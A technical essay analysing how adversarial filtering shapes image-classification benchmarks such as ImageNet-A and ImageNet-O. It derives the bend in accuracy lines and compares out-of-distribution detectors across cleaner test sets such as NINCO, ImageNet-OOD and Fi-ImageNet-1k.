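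The only models that consistently rose clearly above the line were trained on more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.2, so quantity alone isn't enough. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the pictures. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the same line.

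On ImageNet-A, by contrast, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The line relating the two accuracies therefore bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the filter model, and Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the filtering.

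### Deriving the bend

A simple model by Recht and colleagues explains the straight line first. They give each picture a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and assume that the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

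$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both sides gives a linear function of $s$. A second test set with a different mean and variance gives another linear function of the same $s$, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line, even if the second set is much harder.

A filter breaks the assumption of a bell curve, because it cuts off the easy side. To see the effect, make the model even simpler and let a classifier get a picture right whenever its skill exceeds the picture's difficulty. Let $a$ be the share of the candidate pool that a classifier gets right and $a_f$ the share that ResNet-50 gets right. Filtering removes every picture below ResNet-50's skill. A weaker classifier gets none of the remaining pictures right, while a stronger one gets those whose difficulty lies between ResNet-50's skill and its own. Its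 score on the filtered set is

$$A = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a - a_f}{1 - a_f}\right)$$

Plotted against accuracy on the pool, accuracy on the filtered set is flat up to ResNet-50's accuracy, $a_f$, and then rises with slope $1/(1-a_f)$. If ResNet-50 gets 90% of the pool right, each further point of accuracy on the pool adds ten points on the filtered set.

Taori and colleagues found a slope of eight or more, which is about what filtering alone would produce. Their horizontal axis shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the 200 ImageNet-A classes, where networks like ResNet-50 can gain at most about ten more points. If such a network starts near 0% on a filtered test set and a perfect classifier would get nearly everything right, accuracy on that set has to rise about 100 points while ordinary accuracy rises by those ten. The match is only approximate because the pool of images that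 was filtered wasn't identical to ImageNet.

Under this formula, a classifier's error rate on the filtered set equals its error rate on the pool divided by ResNet-50's. A classifier that makes half as many errors as ResNet-50 on the pool has 50% accuracy on the filtered set, and one that makes a quarter as many has 75%.

One can try this rule on scores that Taesiri and colleagues measured, using accuracy on all of ImageNet as a rough substitute for accuracy on the pool. ResNet-50 scores 75.75% on ImageNet, so the rule predicts that a model will score about four points on ImageNet-A for every point it scores above ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

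| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A, predicted | ImageNet-A, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.69% | 8% | 7.01% |
| Swin-B | 83.37% | 31% | 34.87% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.49% | 32% | 33.99% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 0% | 9.64% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 0% | 71.28% |

The first three predictions are surprisingly close for such a crude rule, although some of that must be luck, because ImageNet and the pool contain different pictures. For these networks, a score on ImageNet-A adds little information beyond their ordinary accuracy.

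The rule fails badly for CLIP because it assumes that all classifiers find the same pictures hard, so that their errors overlap as much as possible. CLIP's score therefore probably reflects both mistakes that differ from other classifiers' and better handling of unusual pictures, but ImageNet-A can't be used to measure how much each contributes.

### How a single fitted line misleads

Estimates of effective robustness are accurate only if the baseline $\beta$ is accurate. If the true relationship is curved and $\beta$ is a single fitted line, some models will appear robust when they are not.

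Imagine five classifiers that follow the formula exactly, with ResNet-50's accuracy set at 90% and a minimum score of 0.5% for guessing. None of them has any special robustness, so a correct baseline would give each an effective robustness of zero. Fitting one line to all five gives these values instead:

| Ordinary accuracy | Score on the filtered set | Effective robustness, ordinary axes | Effective robustness, logit axes |
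|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.5% | +16 | 0 |
| 86% | 0.5% | −4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5% | −24 | −2 |
| 94% | 40% | −4 | +28 |
| 98% | 80% | +16 | −5 |

On ordinary axes, the worst classifier looks as robust as the best one. It scores 16 points above its prediction only because the prediction is about −15%, which is impossible. Logit axes prevent negative predictions, but they make the fourth classifier look remarkably robust, though it is only somewhat better than the filter model. A researcher who had just invented that classifier's method could easily mistake its 28 points for a breakthrough.

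Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting one line to models less accurate than ResNet-50 and another to models more accurate. The two-part fit corrects for ordinary accuracy but not for how closely a model resembles the filter model. ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 have the same ordinary accuracy, yet the transformer does better on ImageNet-A and worse on ObjectNet. With any baseline that depends only on ordinary accuracy, the filter's effect on these two networks would appear as a difference in robustness.

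### Whether filtering makes a harder test

Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. Weaker networks score much lower on ImageNet-A than on unfiltered sets, but accuracy on ImageNet-A rises quickly as networks improve, while progress on the unfiltered sets is slow. They compare this with SWAG, an adversarially filtered language dataset that BERT nearly solved soon after the dataset's release.

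The steep slope is weak evidence for this conclusion. In the simple model, halving a classifier's errors on the pool also halves its errors on the filtered set. Progress looks faster on the filtered set only because each remaining picture makes up a larger share of the total.

A fairer comparison uses the percentage by which a newer model reduces errors. CLIP ViT-L/14 makes about 71% fewer errors than a retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, and about 47% fewer than the standard ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. By this measure, CLIP made faster progress on the filtered set. ViT-L/14 is now more accurate on ImageNet-A than on ObjectNet, though ViT-B/32 is still more accurate on ObjectNet.

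A better argument for the conclusion is that scores on a set made with a simple filter have to rise once classifiers are clearly better than the filter model, however similar they are to it. An unfiltered set has no comparable limit on its difficulty. ObjectNet, for example, could have stayed difficult for every future model if its random poses had been hard enough.

The real ImageNet-A filter was stricter, and people chose the final pictures, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly. But the conclusion seems right if it keeps the word "necessarily". Filtering made the test extremely hard for ResNet-50 and other models of its time, but did not ensure that it would stay hard.

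Makers of test sets can also find difficult pictures without a model. Recht and colleagues point out that they could have made a harder set than ImageNetV2 by choosing pictures with lower selection frequencies. On average, more than half of the workers would still have selected those pictures. The set would be hard because people hesitate over its pictures, which is a different kind of difficulty from the one ImageNet-A's makers wanted.

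### Scores since 2012

Because of the bend, ImageNet-A scores understate progress below ResNet-50's level and exaggerate progress just above it. Taesiri and colleagues measured 14.23% on ObjectNet for AlexNet, from 2012, and 36.18% for ResNet-50, from 2015. On ImageNet-A, AlexNet scores 1.75% and a retrained ResNet-50 scores about 2.2%.

Scores on ImageNet-A rose quickly, from about 2% for DenseNet-121 in 2019 to 28.2% for DeiT-base in 2021, and to 83.7% for a classifier trained on extra data. Extra data helped much less on ImageNetV2. In the best case Taori and colleagues found, it reduced the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

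By late 2026, models were also scoring much higher on the unfiltered sets. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) tests variants of CLIP and of two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP. One MetaCLIP variant scores 95.75% on ImageNet, 92.52% on ImageNetV2 and 91.25% on ObjectNet. The gap between its ImageNet and ObjectNet scores is 4.5 points, about a tenth of the gap in 2019.

These figures are mean recalls, averaged over classes, and may not be comparable with the older top-1 accuracies. A score above 95% on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with estimates that 6% to 20% of its validation labels are wrong. To score that high, a classifier would have to reproduce many of the wrong labels or be scored more leniently.

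### Training on similar pictures

A model is more likely to have seen the test photographs from ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 during training than those from ObjectNet. The first two sets use pictures that were already online, while workers took ObjectNet's photographs for the test.

Barbu and colleagues also forbid training models on ObjectNet. They put a red border one pixel wide around each picture so that copies are easier to find if they end up in a training set. Users must remove the border before testing. Researchers discovered this kind of overlap between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs, and it cast doubt on some published results.

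CLIP's large lead over ResNet-50 on ObjectNet therefore makes it unlikely that memorised test pictures explain most of its success on ImageNet-A. They could still explain part of it, but determining how much would require searching CLIP's training data for the 7,500 photographs.

Training on pictures similar to the test pictures can affect a model's score even when no test picture is in the training data. ImageNet-A's dragonflies came from iNaturalist, and they would no longer be unusual to a model trained on millions of other pictures from that site. Taori and colleagues raise this problem for ImageNet-R, because the Instagram pictures used to train some of their best models may also include paintings and cartoons. A high score is still an achievement in that case, but it means that the model has learned about more kinds of pictures, not that it can handle a kind it has never seen.

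### How often failures occur and whether they exist

A filtered set proves that certain failures exist. ImageNet-A contains thousands of clear photographs that people can mostly recognise but many networks misclassify. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs is less direct evidence of these failures. The finding remains true of the networks of 2019, even though later networks have improved.

But a filtered set can't tell us how common these failures are. Let $k$ be the share of the pool that ends up in the test set, $A_g$ the score of model $g$ on the test set, and $e_g$ its error rate on the rest of the pool. Its overall error rate on the pool is

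$$P(g \text{ wrong}) = k(1 - A_g) + (1-k)\,e_g$$

ImageNet-A measures only $A_g$. For the dragonflies, $k$ is about 0.1%, since 80 of the 81,413 downloaded photographs are in the final set. DeiT-base misclassifies about 72% of ImageNet-A. If it misclassifies the same share of the 80 dragonfly photographs, the final set contains about 57 of its failures, or 0.07% of the download. If it also misclassifies 72% of the 8,925 photographs that passed the first filter, its failures make up at least 8% of the download. The second percentage is more than 100 times the first, and both leave out any photographs that ResNet-50 got right and DeiT-base would get wrong.

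An unfiltered set does estimate an average error rate, and the sampling error can be small. With 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2 measures a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. But the estimate applies only to the kind of pictures the set was drawn from. ImageNetV2 covers Flickr pictures from a certain period with certain selection frequencies, and ObjectNet covers movable household objects in random poses. Someone who wants to know how often a classifier will fail on a farm needs a random sample of photographs from farms.

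Unfiltered sets tend to miss rare failures. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a particular kind of dragonfly photograph that makes up 1% of the total. ImageNetV2 has ten pictures per class, so it has about a 10% chance of including one of these. A download of 81,413 dragonfly photographs would contain about 800, and filtering would keep those that the filter model misclassifies.

### Filtered sets as stress tests

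Hendrycks and colleagues argue that judging classifiers by their performance on easy pictures can hide their shortcomings. On this view, ImageNet-A is a stress test. Its images don't need to be common, because its purpose is to find weaknesses that average accuracy on ordinary images wouldn't reveal.

This defence is good when a few bad errors matter more than average accuracy. A classifier that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe if the remaining 1% is confident mistakes about clearly visible objects. The defence is also good when someone can choose which pictures to submit, because an attacker will look for these mistakes. In both cases, it doesn't matter much that the test overstates how often they occur.

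The comparison with bridges works less well for ranking classifiers, because a 40-tonne load is the same for every bridge, but ImageNet-A is not equally hard for every classifier. Its pictures were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and they are much easier for CLIP. A stress test for CLIP needs pictures that CLIP gets wrong, such as those in ImageNet-Hard.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using ImageNet-A to check whether a method improves robustness. A failed check is hard to interpret because of the bend. A ResNet-50 trained with a new method usually has about the same ordinary accuracy as before, which puts it at the bend, where ImageNet-A scores are close to zero. It could become noticeably better at recognising unusual pictures and still misclassify nearly all the images in ImageNet-A.

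Taori and colleagues found that training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave a ResNet-50 model 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but this training adds less than two points on ImageNet-A. The floor created by ImageNet-A's filter could hide a real improvement on ordinary photographs, so the unfiltered sets ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are more informative here. Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on either set, so the method seems to help with paintings and cartoons but not with new photographs.

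Two of the video tests that Taori and colleagues used stress every model equally. Each example is a short series of frames that look nearly the same to a person. A classifier gets credit only if it is right on the main frame and on all the similar frames around it, of which there are up to 20. Each model is judged on its own worst frame, so none benefits from a filter that targeted another model's mistakes. This approach needs many versions of each picture, and it finds only failures that a small change in the scene can trigger. It can't show whether a classifier misreads a cow on a beach, for example, unless someone has filmed one.

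## ImageNet-O and the filtering of images from unknown classes

Unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which all have a correct label, those in ImageNet-O are supposed to belong to none of ImageNet-1K's classes. Ideally, a classifier would give every class low confidence on them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising images from unknown classes, usually from some measure of the classifier's uncertainty. For example, a wildlife camera whose classifier was trained on 50 species could use OOD detection to flag a picture of a 51st for a person to check, instead of recording the wrong animal.

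The standard detector treats an image as unknown if the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top class, falls below a threshold.

### Choosing the 2,000 images

Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, also called ImageNet-21K. They removed everything in ImageNet-1K and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the images that the model assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence (they don't say how high), then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand.

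Earlier tests had used photographs of textures, scenes from Places365 or computer-generated blobs as the unknown images. A detector can spot some of these from the statistics of small patches, without recognising anything in the picture. ImageNet-O takes its images from ImageNet-22K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the main difference should be in what the pictures show. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops, and ImageNet-O has pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

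ImageNet-O's list of 200 known classes differs from ImageNet-A's and includes many household objects. The known images in the test are the 10,000 ImageNet validation images from these classes. The detector has to separate them from the 2,000 images from unknown classes, using a classifier's confidence over the 200 known classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against training on ImageNet-22K because they expect that doing so would make the test trivial. In their own experiment, however, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and then training it further on ImageNet-1K raised its score only from 16.20% to 21.86%.

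### Precision, recall and the chance level

These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a measure that covers all possible thresholds at once. To compute it, one sorts the 12,000 images from least to most confident and flags the first $k$ as unknown. Precision, $P_k$, is the share of flagged images that really are unknown. Recall, $R_k$, is the share of the 2,000 unknown images that the detector has flagged so far. AUPR averages precision as recall rises from 0 to 1:

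$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

A perfect detector puts all the unknown images first and scores 100%. If a detector sorts the images at random, about the same share of any flagged group will be unknown as in the whole test. Its precision therefore stays near

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} = 16.67\%$$

whatever the threshold, and so does its AUPR. A detector can do worse than this. If it ranked every unknown image as more familiar than every known one, it would score about 8.8%.

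### Scores at and below chance

Most of the older networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested score close to chance, and several score below it.

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 16.20% |
| VGG-16 | 16.58% |
| *Random sorting* | *16.67%* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

It may seem odd that a network could do worse than random sorting, but selecting for high confidence can easily cause this. Suppose a ResNet-50 gives 3,000 of the 10,000 known images less than 50% confidence, and the filter keeps only unknown images above 50%. The detector's first 3,000 flags are then all wrong. Even if the unknown images are evenly mixed with the other 7,000 known ones, precision at recall $r$ is only

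$$P(r) = \frac{2{,}000\,r}{3{,}000 + 9{,}000\,r}$$

and the area under this curve is about 12%. The same ResNet-50 could do much better than chance on a random sample of unknown images, because the filter would not have removed the ones it was unsure about.

The ResNet-50 in the table is a retrained copy, and it still scores no better than chance. This suggests that the confident mistakes persist after retraining, and DenseNet-121's score suggests that they also occur in other designs. ResNet-18 may score lowest because AUPR also depends on the known images. A weak network often has low confidence on those too, so it flags many of them as unknown.

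Better networks gain less on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base classifies 13 times as many ImageNet-A photographs correctly as the retrained ResNet-50, but its AUPR on ImageNet-O is only 8.6 points higher.

### A filter made of a model and a scoring rule

The ImageNet-A filter could compare ResNet-50's answers with the correct labels. Unknown images have no correct label among the known classes, so the ImageNet-O filter needs a rule for turning the network's output into a measure of familiarity. For a pool $P$, a model $f$, a scoring rule $s$ and a threshold $t$, the filtered set is

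$$D_{f,s} = \{x \in P : s_f(x) > t\}$$

Here $f$ is ResNet-50 and $s$ is the maximum softmax probability. A different scoring rule with the same network would have kept different images. A detector can therefore score higher on ImageNet-O because its rule is better, or merely because its rule makes different mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three alternatives, and none helped much:

- **Maximum logit:** This rule uses the highest class score before softmax. It lowered DenseNet-121's AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised that of a large ResNeXt-101 from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten networks, it was slightly worse than softmax confidence.
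- **A confidence branch:** They trained a ResNet with an extra output that estimates its own confidence. It scored 14.3%, about two points less than softmax confidence.
- **Rotation prediction:** They trained a ResNet-50 to also predict how far an image had been turned. Its score stayed at 16.2%.

These results show that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. But the maximum logit comes from the same class scores as softmax confidence, so it isn't a very independent check.

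### Detectors that use a network's features

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, compared softmax confidence with detectors that use a network's features, the list of numbers $h$ it computes just before the class scores. One of these, the nearest-neighbour detector, measures how far $h$ is from the features of the most similar training images. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class average $\mu_c$, which takes into account how the features normally vary together, as described by their covariance $\Sigma$:

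$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

A third uses the cosine similarity between $h$ and the class averages, which depends on direction and not on length.

Bitterwolf and colleagues mainly report a false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of images from known classes, then measure the share of images from unknown classes that it also accepts. A lower rate is better, and a detector that sorted images at random would have a rate of 95%.

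The table shows their results for BiT-S, an enlarged ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1K. The plants are iNaturalist species with no class in ImageNet-1K, and NINCO is a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built by hand. Neither set was filtered for confident mistakes. The rates for ImageNet-O and the plants are for samples from which the researchers had removed any image showing a known class.

| Detector | ImageNet-O | Plants | NINCO |
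|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 96.8% | 59.8% | 78.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.1% | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.6% | 60.6% | 83.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 64.4% | 38.6% | 72.1% |

A researcher who tested only on ImageNet-O would greatly overestimate the three feature-based detectors. All three beat softmax confidence there by 29 to 34 points, but the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors do worse than softmax confidence on the other two sets. Only cosine similarity does better on all three sets, and its gain shrinks from 32 points on ImageNet-O to 7 on NINCO.

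The filter is a likely cause of the nearest-neighbour detector's gain over softmax confidence, because it made the test as hard as possible for softmax confidence on a ResNet. But the type of picture may also matter. The nearest-neighbour detector accepts only 9.4% of ordinary texture photographs, compared with 71.9% for softmax confidence, and those photographs were not filtered by confidence. ImageNet-O contains some texture-like subjects, such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper, and these could explain part of the gain.

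Some gains on ImageNet-O also appear on NINCO. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis detector lowered the false positive rate from 58.3% to 29.1% on ImageNet-O and from 51.9% to 27.5% on NINCO. The nearest-neighbour detector again lowered the rate on ImageNet-O, by 12 points, but raised it by 11 points on NINCO.

The choice of filtering network matters as well as the rule. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B with softmax confidence accepts 64.7% of NINCO images, fewer than any of the six transformers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, but 91.3% of ImageNet-O images, more than any of them. This reversal would occur if ImageNet-O penalized networks that resemble ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt's training could also have made it overconfident about the kinds of pictures in ImageNet-O.

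Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which a camera might produce if something covered its lens. ConvNeXt-B rejected all the black images when it used softmax confidence, but accepted all of them when it used the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet-O is badly suited to finding this sort of failure because its filter removes the images that softmax confidence handles well.

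### Newer detectors for CLIP models

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a rule called LogitGap. They noticed that a known image tends to produce one high class score and many low ones, while an unknown image produces a flatter pattern. If $z'_1, z'_2, \dots$ are the class scores from highest to lowest, LogitGap is the average gap between the highest and the next $N-1$:

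$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z'_1 - z'_j\right)$$

The lowest scores are ignored because they are mostly noise, and $N$ defaults to a fifth of the number of classes. The table gives false positive rates for CLIP ViT-B/16 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known. ImageNet-OOD is another hand-checked set.

| Scoring rule | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.9% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
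| Maximum logit | 77.2% | 79.4% | 75.9% |
| LogitGap | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

LogitGap beats softmax confidence by 3 to 5 points on all three sets, so its advantage doesn't depend on ImageNet-O's filter. The maximum logit is slightly worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet-O but 5 points better on ImageNet-OOD. With softmax confidence, ImageNet-O is the easiest of the three sets for CLIP, so much of what made it hard for a ResNet-50 doesn't carry over to this model.

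Liang and colleagues also report an AUPR of 99.03% for LogitGap on ImageNet-O. This isn't comparable with DeiT-base's 24.8%, because they seem to treat the known images as the ones to find. With 50,000 known images and 2,000 unknown ones, a random detector would then score about 96%.

CLIP models also allow a different approach, because they compare images with words. A detector can give the model names of things outside the known classes and flag an image if it matches those names better than the names of the known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested this with eight CLIP-type models. They used about 24,600 extra names, some from WordNet and some suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as close relatives of each known class. Compared with softmax confidence, this reduced the average false positive rate from 60.8% to 47.6% on ImageNet-O, from 60.9% to 40.7%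 on NINCO and from 65.7% to 53.6% on ImageNet-OOD. The improvement on ImageNet-O is not unusually large compared with the other two, so ImageNet-O's filtering is unlikely to explain it.

### Known objects among the unknown images

All these tests assume that the unknown images contain nothing from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular test sets. In ImageNet-O, 78 of the 387 images they could judge (20.2%, with a margin of error of about 4 points) contained an object from one of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. If the sample is typical, around 400 of the 2,000 images in ImageNet-O contain such an object.

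Some of these errors come from overlapping class names. For example, ImageNet-1K has classes for scales and cucumbers, while ImageNet-22K has separate classes for analytical balances, which are a kind of scale, and pickles, which are usually cucumbers. In other images, an object from an ImageNet-1K class appears in the background or beside the main subject. Removing all the ImageNet-1K images from the pool solves neither problem, because the remaining images can still show the same kinds of objects.

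Keeping only the images that ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence raises the share that contain a known object, much as keeping only misclassified images raises the share with label errors. Suppose 5% of the images in a pool contain a known object. ResNet-50 is highly confident about 60% of these, because it recognises the object, and about 5% of the rest. The filter then keeps 7.75% of the pool, made up of 3% with a known object and 4.75% without one. The share of images with a known object therefore rises from 5% to 39%.

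Despite this, ImageNet-O is cleaner than the unfiltered sets that other researchers drew from the same database. In four of those sets, 32.1% to 53.4% of the images contained a known object. The people who selected ImageNet-O's images by hand must have rejected many such images. Measuring how much the filter added would require checking the images from before that selection.

These errors penalise models for correct answers. One photograph in the sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined shows a flying fox, a large bat that has no class in ImageNet-1K, with some oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a mistake. ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as correctly rejecting an unknown image.

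The size of the penalty varies by model. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the affected images from their ImageNet-O sample, the softmax false positive rate fell from 63.0% to 58.3% for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For BiT-S it fell only from 97.0% to 96.8%, because that network accepts nearly every image. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a larger relative change for EVA02-L, a much stronger transformer. With the best of 21 detectors, it accepts 18.0% of the full ImageNet-O and 12.3% of the cleaned sample, so cleaning lowers its apparent error rate by about a third.

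Contaminated images can distort comparisons between strong models, but they can't explain why the older networks score so low. A detector that perfectly separated images with known objects from images without them would rank the 20.2% of ImageNet-O that shows known objects among the known images, and its AUPR would still be about 87%. This limit may be higher in the original test, where only 200 of the 1,000 classes count as known. DeiT-base scores 24.8%, far below either limit.

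### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid these errors. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, most of them species photographed for iNaturalist. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators, and used a vision transformer's top five predictions to remind them of classes they might have missed. They dropped an image if any part of an object from an ImageNet class was visible or if they weren't sure.

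They were equally strict about the meaning of class names. For instance, they didn't accept photographs of Sumatran orangutans as images from an unknown class. The scientific name in ImageNet's label refers only to the Bornean species, but the label also includes the plain word "orangutan".

NINCO includes classes chosen for their difficulty, but its individual images were not selected by a model's confidence. Some classes are still hard to detect. The best detector in the NINCO study, a vision transformer using the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, often as bagels. Models can learn to distinguish such similar-looking classes. A transformer trained to name ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92% of those fur seals as fur seals.

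They report a separate false positive rate for each class so users can see which kinds of unknown image a detector misses. A single average can hide a complete failure on one class. The average also depends on which classes the test's makers chose, and no one can randomly sample everything a camera might photograph.

William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky released ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,802 images, in 2023. The images come from ImageNet-21K, as ImageNet-O's do, which makes the set a closer comparison for ImageNet-O than NINCO is. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, however, inspected the images to remove known objects.

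### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the mistakes of human annotators

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues took unknown images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set. Another project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. One of these shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

Two annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images, using a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and examples of the most similar known classes. A third annotator joined them to discuss disagreements, and they accepted an image only if they all agreed on a specific name for what it showed. They confirmed 655 images as unknown, found a known object in 962 and couldn't settle the other 980. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class, 197 did show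 one, which suggests that even careful annotators find it hard to rule out all 1,000 classes.

The table compares false positive rates on four sets, using the best of 21 detectors for each model and set. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes all the rates a little too low.

| Model | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
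| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.9% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | 18.0% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

For six of the eight models in the study, ImageNet-O is easier than ImageNet-OOD, even though ImageNet-O still contains images with known objects. ResNet-50 shows the largest difference in the other direction, as expected, because the filter used that architecture. But that difference is only 5 points, so the filter no longer makes ImageNet-O exceptionally hard once researchers can choose among many detectors.

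Part of the modern models' success may come from pretraining on ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16 and EVA02-L all trained on it before their final training on ImageNet-1K, so they may already have learned the classes that ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD treat as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against such pretraining.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the others for every model, and its images were also filtered in a way, because ImageNet's original annotators had mistaken each one for a member of a known class. The set therefore consists of human mistakes instead of a ResNet-50's, which doesn't obviously favour one network design over another. It could still be unfair to all classifiers trained on ImageNet, because the training images went through the same kind of vote and probably contain similar errors. If a few training images of Denison barbs are labelled "electric ray",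 a network that confidently gives Denison barbs that label is doing what it was trained to do.

The CLIP-type models can distinguish most of the unknown objects once they have names for them. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the models the correct names of everything in Fi-ImageNet-1k as extra labels, which no real detector would have, the average false positive rate fell to 13.8%, and the best model, SigLIP 2, reached 6.0%.
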